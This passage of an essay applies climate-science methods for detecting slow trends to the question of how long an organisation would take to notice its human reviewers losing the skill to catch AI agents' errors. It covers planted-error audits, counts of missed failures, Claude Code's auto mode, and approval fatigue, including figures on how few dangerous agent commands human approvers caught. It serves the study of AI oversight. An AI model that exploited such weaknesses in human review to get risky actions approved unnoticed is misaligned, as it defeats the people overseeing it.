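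A starting rate of 80 percent may also be too high. The software vendor Hyrax describes a test by Anthropic in which people who had to approve an agent's commands caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6 percent. If case B started from that rate, a decline of half a percentage point a year would take about 18 years to detect, and by then the rate would have fallen by about two thirds.

Case C needs no planted errors, because the organisation counts the serious failures that its reviewers missed and that came to light later. Suppose there are 10 in the first year and the number rises by 0.5 a year. The number of rare, independent events typically varies by the square root of its average, here about 3.2, so detecting the rise takes 5.1 × (3.2/0.5)^(2/3), or about 17 years. By then the reviewers would have missed about 70 more failures than if the rate had stayed at 10 a year.

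The noise in case C also grows with the count. Gerrodette gives a version of his formula for surveys whose precision changes in this way, which gives a wait of 20 years. Sharing reports would help much more than refining the formula. If ten similar organisations pooled their records, they would start with 100 failures a year, rising by 5 each year, and could detect the rise in about 8 years.

But a count of failures is less informative about the reviewers than a test with planted errors, because the count also depends on how much work the AI does and how well it does it.

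These are detection times, and the time of emergence can come earlier. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, the change emerges after about five months in case A, 16 years in case B and 13 years in case C. But these emergence times assume that the trend is already known.

### How much is lost by then

The loss at detection is the yearly decline, b, multiplied by the number of years, n. For annual audits this is

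b × n = 5.1 × σ^(2/3) × b^(1/3)

The loss therefore grows with the cube root of the rate of decline, so a decline eight times as fast doubles the loss. In case B, a decline of 0.5 points a year shows after 20 years, when the loss is 10 points. A decline of 2 points a year shows after only 8 years, but the loss by then is 16 points.

More planted errors reduce the loss, but slowly. To halve it, the organisation would need eight times as many.

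| Case | Assumed change per year | Assumed noise | Years to detect | Change by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 points | 2 points, monthly | 1.1 | 11 points |
| A, slower rise | 2 points | 2 points, monthly | 3.2 | 6 points |
| B, 100 errors | 0.5 points | 4 points | 20 | 10 points |
| B, 400 errors | 0.5 points | 2 points | 13 | 6 points |
| B, 1,600 errors | 0.5 points | 1 point | 8 | 4 points |
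| B, slower decline | 0.25 points | 4 points | 32 | 8 points |
| B, faster decline | 2 points | 4 points | 8 | 16 points |
| C | 0.5 failures | 3.2 failures | 17 | 9 failures a year |
| C, ten organisations | 5 failures | 10 failures | 8 | 41 failures a year |

The annual cases assume that noise is independent from one year to the next. That may be wrong if the same tired team reviews for several years. An autocorrelation of 0.3 between years would lengthen case B from 20 years to 25 and raise the loss to more than 12 points.

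By the time it is detected, a slow decline has done less damage to the reviewers' skill than a fast one, as the last column shows, but it has let more errors through because it has gone on for longer. Suppose the reviewers check work containing 1,000 real errors a year. Over the 20 years before anyone detects the slow decline in case B, they miss about 1,000 more errors than they would have missed at their original skill. With the faster decline, they miss about 650 more in 8 years. Which decline is worse depends on whether the organisation is more worried about lost skill or missed errors.

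If the organisation mainly needs people who can take over in an emergency, how much skill remains matters most. Gerrodette cites a similar point about rare and endangered species, for which the total percentage lost by the time a decline is detected may matter most in planning surveys.

### Does the method carry over from climate?

Greenhouse gases build up gradually, but companies can adopt AI in jumps. On 24 March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a setting in which Claude decides which actions to take, while safeguards check them before they run. The setting became available to all users on 10 July. *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that Anthropic planned to make it the default for Pro, Max and Team customers from 14 August.

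At a company on one of those plans, the share in case A could jump within days. Suppose it jumps by 20 points halfway through a two-year record and is otherwise flat. A straight line fitted to that record would show a steady rise of 15 points a year that never happened.

Jumps are easier to detect than gradual changes if their dates are known. In case B, detecting a sudden drop of 10 points would take only about four audits before it and four after it, whereas the same loss spread over 20 years takes the full 20 years to detect. But a jump can hide a slow decline. If the organisation has to estimate one jump of unknown size in the middle of the record, the wait to detect the decline grows from 20 years to 32.

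Jumps seem less likely in case B than in case A. A new default immediately changes what people do, but their skill presumably fades over months or years. Customers who get the new default at different times could also serve as comparison groups. Hyrax notes that auto mode remained optional for Anthropic's Enterprise customers, although large companies probably supervise AI differently from other customers.

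The AI systems also change during the record, which is harder to correct for. *Who's in Charge?* analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations but could not explain why signs of disempowerment became more common. The rise took several months, so the release of new models alone doesn't explain it well. A shift towards riskier subjects can't explain all of it either, because the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may also have become more willing to disclose their problems. A longer record of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

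Testing people with the AI off avoids much of the difficulty, since a new model can't directly change the score. But the planted errors will gradually become dated, so an organisation could replace them in stages, keeping some old ones in every audit.

The people keeping a record sometimes change its definition. In November 2025, the US Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* reports that the measured share had climbed gradually to about 10 percent, and that the new wording raised it to 17 percent at once. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives figures between 17 and 20 percent for the following six months. The new wording therefore raised the measured share by more than twice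 the range of those later figures.

Asking some respondents both questions for a while would measure such a jump. Much smaller changes can distort audits of reviewers. In the test that Hyrax describes, people blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. If an organisation moved its audit from the start of a session to the end, the score could fall by about 12 percentage points without any loss of skill, which is more than case B's reviewers lose in 20 years. The audit has to keep the time of day, the workload and the errors the same each time.

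The biggest difference is that climate scientists had a physical theory of the signal. Nobody has a comparable theory of how fast reviewers lose skill, so the 0.5 points a year in case B is a guess, and the 20-year estimate depends heavily on it.

Climate scientists sometimes lack a good forecast too. Weatherhead and colleagues suggest choosing a reference trend and then testing how much the detection time depends on it. They did this for ultraviolet radiation at 14 places in the United States. If radiation rose by 5 percent a decade everywhere, the rise would be detectable after 16 years in El Paso and 20 in Detroit. But past ozone loss suggested a rise of only 1.7 percent a decade in El Paso and 3.2 percent in Detroit. With those trends, detection would take 33 years in El Paso and 26 in Detroit. The assumed trend can therefore change which place is better to monitor, as well as the detection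 date, and the same could be true when choosing which teams in a company to monitor for a decline in oversight.

An organisation can also calculate the slowest decline its audits would reliably detect, without forecasting the decline itself. Five annual audits of 100 errors each would reliably detect a decline of about 4 points a year, and ten would detect one of about 1.5 points a year. If a decline of 1 point a year would be unacceptable, ten such audits are not enough. This seems to be the best use of the formula while nobody knows the true rate.

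### The wait for proof that a remedy works

Once people detect the decline and act on it, they will have to wait again to learn whether their remedy is working. Climate scientists have estimated the length of this second wait for cuts in emissions.

Tebaldi and Friedlingstein, in *Delayed detection of climate mitigation benefits due to climate inertia and variability*, used five climate models, each run three times under strong emission cuts and three times under each of two higher-emission paths. For each higher path, they paired every run under strong cuts with every run under that path, which gave 225 pairs, and calculated the temperature difference year by year. They then found the year from which each difference showed a significant trend that lasted for the rest of the century.

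In the median pair, the benefit appeared in global temperature 25 to 30 years after the emissions paths separated. It took about 45 years to appear in 95 percent of pairs when the alternative was very high emissions, and 55 when it was moderate emissions. The median for individual regions was mostly 30 to 45 years. Comparisons between runs of the same model under the same emissions, made as a check, never showed a lasting trend.

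The wait is long partly because the oceans respond slowly and partly because the benefit is a difference between two noisy series. The benefit appeared much sooner in carbon dioxide concentrations, after about 10 years, because they vary little from year to year.

The same arithmetic applies to oversight. Suppose that in case B the organisation gives half its teams regular practice without AI, which stops their decline, while the other teams keep losing 0.5 points a year. If it tests each half with 100 errors a year, the difference between them has a noise of 5.7 points, and the benefit takes 26 years to show. Detecting the decline had already taken 20 years, so the total is 46 years.

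A stronger remedy would show much sooner. If practice raised the catch rate by 2 points a year while the other teams' rates kept declining, the organisation could detect the difference in about 9 years. If practice restored all 10 lost points at once, about four audits would be enough to detect the difference.

The remedy that shows results soonest may not be the most valuable. Samset, Fuglestvedt and Lund (2020), in *Delayed emergence of a global temperature response after emission mitigation*, estimated when cuts to individual pollutants starting in 2020 would make a significant difference to global temperature in at least two thirds of simulated comparisons. The effect of eliminating soot emissions would show by 2028, but would avoid only 0.09 degrees of warming by 2100. The effect of eliminating carbon dioxide emissions would show in 2033 and avoid 1.05 degrees. If carbon dioxide emissions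 were instead cut by 5 percent a year, the effect would not show until 2044.

The effect of eliminating sulphur pollution would be detectable earliest of all, in 2026, but as extra warming, because sulphur particles cool the planet. Similarly, if a team's members practised working without AI, their output might fall immediately, years before anyone could show that they were catching more errors. A manager who judged the practice programme by its first visible effect would probably cancel it.

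Samset and colleagues worry about a public backlash against climate policies that seem to do nothing. They recommend tracking emissions and concentrations instead of temperature for the first few decades. For oversight, the nearest equivalent of emissions might be the number of hours people spend working without AI, which an organisation could check within months. These hours would be weaker evidence than emissions, because physics links emissions to warming, but it is still unclear how much practice people need to keep a given level of skill.

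In *Uncertainty in near-term temperature evolution must not obscure assessments of climate mitigation*, Lanson, Pfleiderer and colleagues (2022) objected that the statistical test causes part of the delay. The test starts with only a few years of data, and they calculated that even a constant difference of 0.15 degrees would take about 10 years to detect. They also argued that scientists can judge the effect of the cuts with less uncertainty by estimating how much of the observed warming people caused, instead of trying to tell two whole temperature records apart. Scientists already make such estimates for past warming and extreme weather.

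In a published reply, Samset, Fuglestvedt and Lund (2022) accepted that their test used short records and recommended using both approaches. But they pointed out that observed temperatures could be misleading. In one pair of their simulations, the world with very high emissions averaged more than 0.2 degrees cooler from 2021 to 2025 than the world with strong cuts. They suggested following several indicators whose natural swings are at least partly independent, such as ocean heat, sea ice and extreme rainfall.

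Lanson and colleagues are right that a good model of the causes can shorten the wait before a change is detectable. That helps climate scientists more than it would help an employer, who has no such model but can compare teams with and without the remedy.

Removing known sources of noise is useful in both fields. *Earlier emergence of a temperature response to mitigation by filtering annual variability* (Samset, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much each year's pattern of sea surface temperatures had raised or lowered the global average, and subtracted it. This cut the year-to-year variation in the observed record by more than half. In the paper's simulations, the benefit of strong emissions cuts compared with very high emissions showed in 2030 instead of 2035, and in another comparison it showed 9 years earlier. An organisation could similarly adjust its audit scores for workload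 or staff turnover. It could not subtract the sampling noise in case B, and could reduce it only by planting more errors.

### Acting before the decline shows

In Scientific American's *Benefits of Cutting Greenhouse Gases Not Apparent for Decades*, Claudia Tebaldi argued that these long delays are a reason to start cutting emissions sooner.

The argument is at least as strong for a skill that takes years to rebuild. Suppose an organisation's reviewers catch 80 percent of planted errors, the lowest safe rate is 70 percent, and retraining takes four years to have any effect. If the organisation plants 400 errors a year and the catch rate falls by 0.5 percentage points a year, the test would detect the decline after 13 years, when the rate is about 74 percent. The rate would fall another 2 points before retraining took effect, leaving it just above the limit.

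If they were losing 2 points a year, the same audits would detect the decline after about 5 years, when the catch rate had already fallen to 70 percent. It would fall to 62 percent before the retraining helped. To stay above the limit, the organisation would have to start retraining after the first year, when the rate had fallen by only 2 points, no more than the noise in a single audit. No reasonable test could justify that decision, so the organisation would have to act on the risk alone.

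It could use a less demanding test instead. Accepting a 20 percent chance of a false alarm would shorten the original 20-year wait in case B to about 15 years and reduce the loss from 10 points to less than 8. Gerrodette notes that researchers usually limit the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent but have no usual limit for missed trends, and that there is often no good reason for this difference. But the gain is fairly modest, and repeating a lenient test every year would produce false alarms quite often.

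The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. If the setting caused all of that difference, a company that withdrew it after a false alarm would complete about a fifth fewer code changes. The true loss may be smaller, because the teams that chose auto mode may already have been more productive.

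Withdrawing auto mode might not restore oversight. Anthropic says that users approve 97 percent of permission requests, and that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that result, but it is plausible because people who approve many actions pay less attention over time. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, describes this effect. Bringing back the requests would make the record in case A look better, but might do very little for the skill measured in case B.

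Measures that take little time are easier to justify without proof of a decline. Working without AI for half a day a month takes about 2.5 percent of people's working time. If an unnoticed decline would do as much harm as losing 25 percent of that time, and the practice would prevent it, the practice is worthwhile whenever the chance of a decline is above 10 percent. The estimates of time and harm are invented, but an organisation could use its own. It could require much stronger evidence before doing something more disruptive, such as taking the AI away altogether.

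If early action works, the decline never appears, and the people who paid for the action may conclude that it was unnecessary. Lanson and colleagues mention the same difficulty with epidemic forecasts, which can prompt precautions that make the forecasts wrong. Introducing the practice to different teams at different times would show what happens without it, but the teams that start later would carry more risk in the meantime, so this makes sense mainly where a missed error does limited harm.

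Continued audits could also show that the worry was exaggerated. In case B, a decline of 0.5 points a year would have a 90 percent chance of showing within 20 years. If the teams without extra practice showed no decline in that time, the organisation would have good reason to spend less on prevention, though a decline of 0.25 points a year could still have gone undetected.
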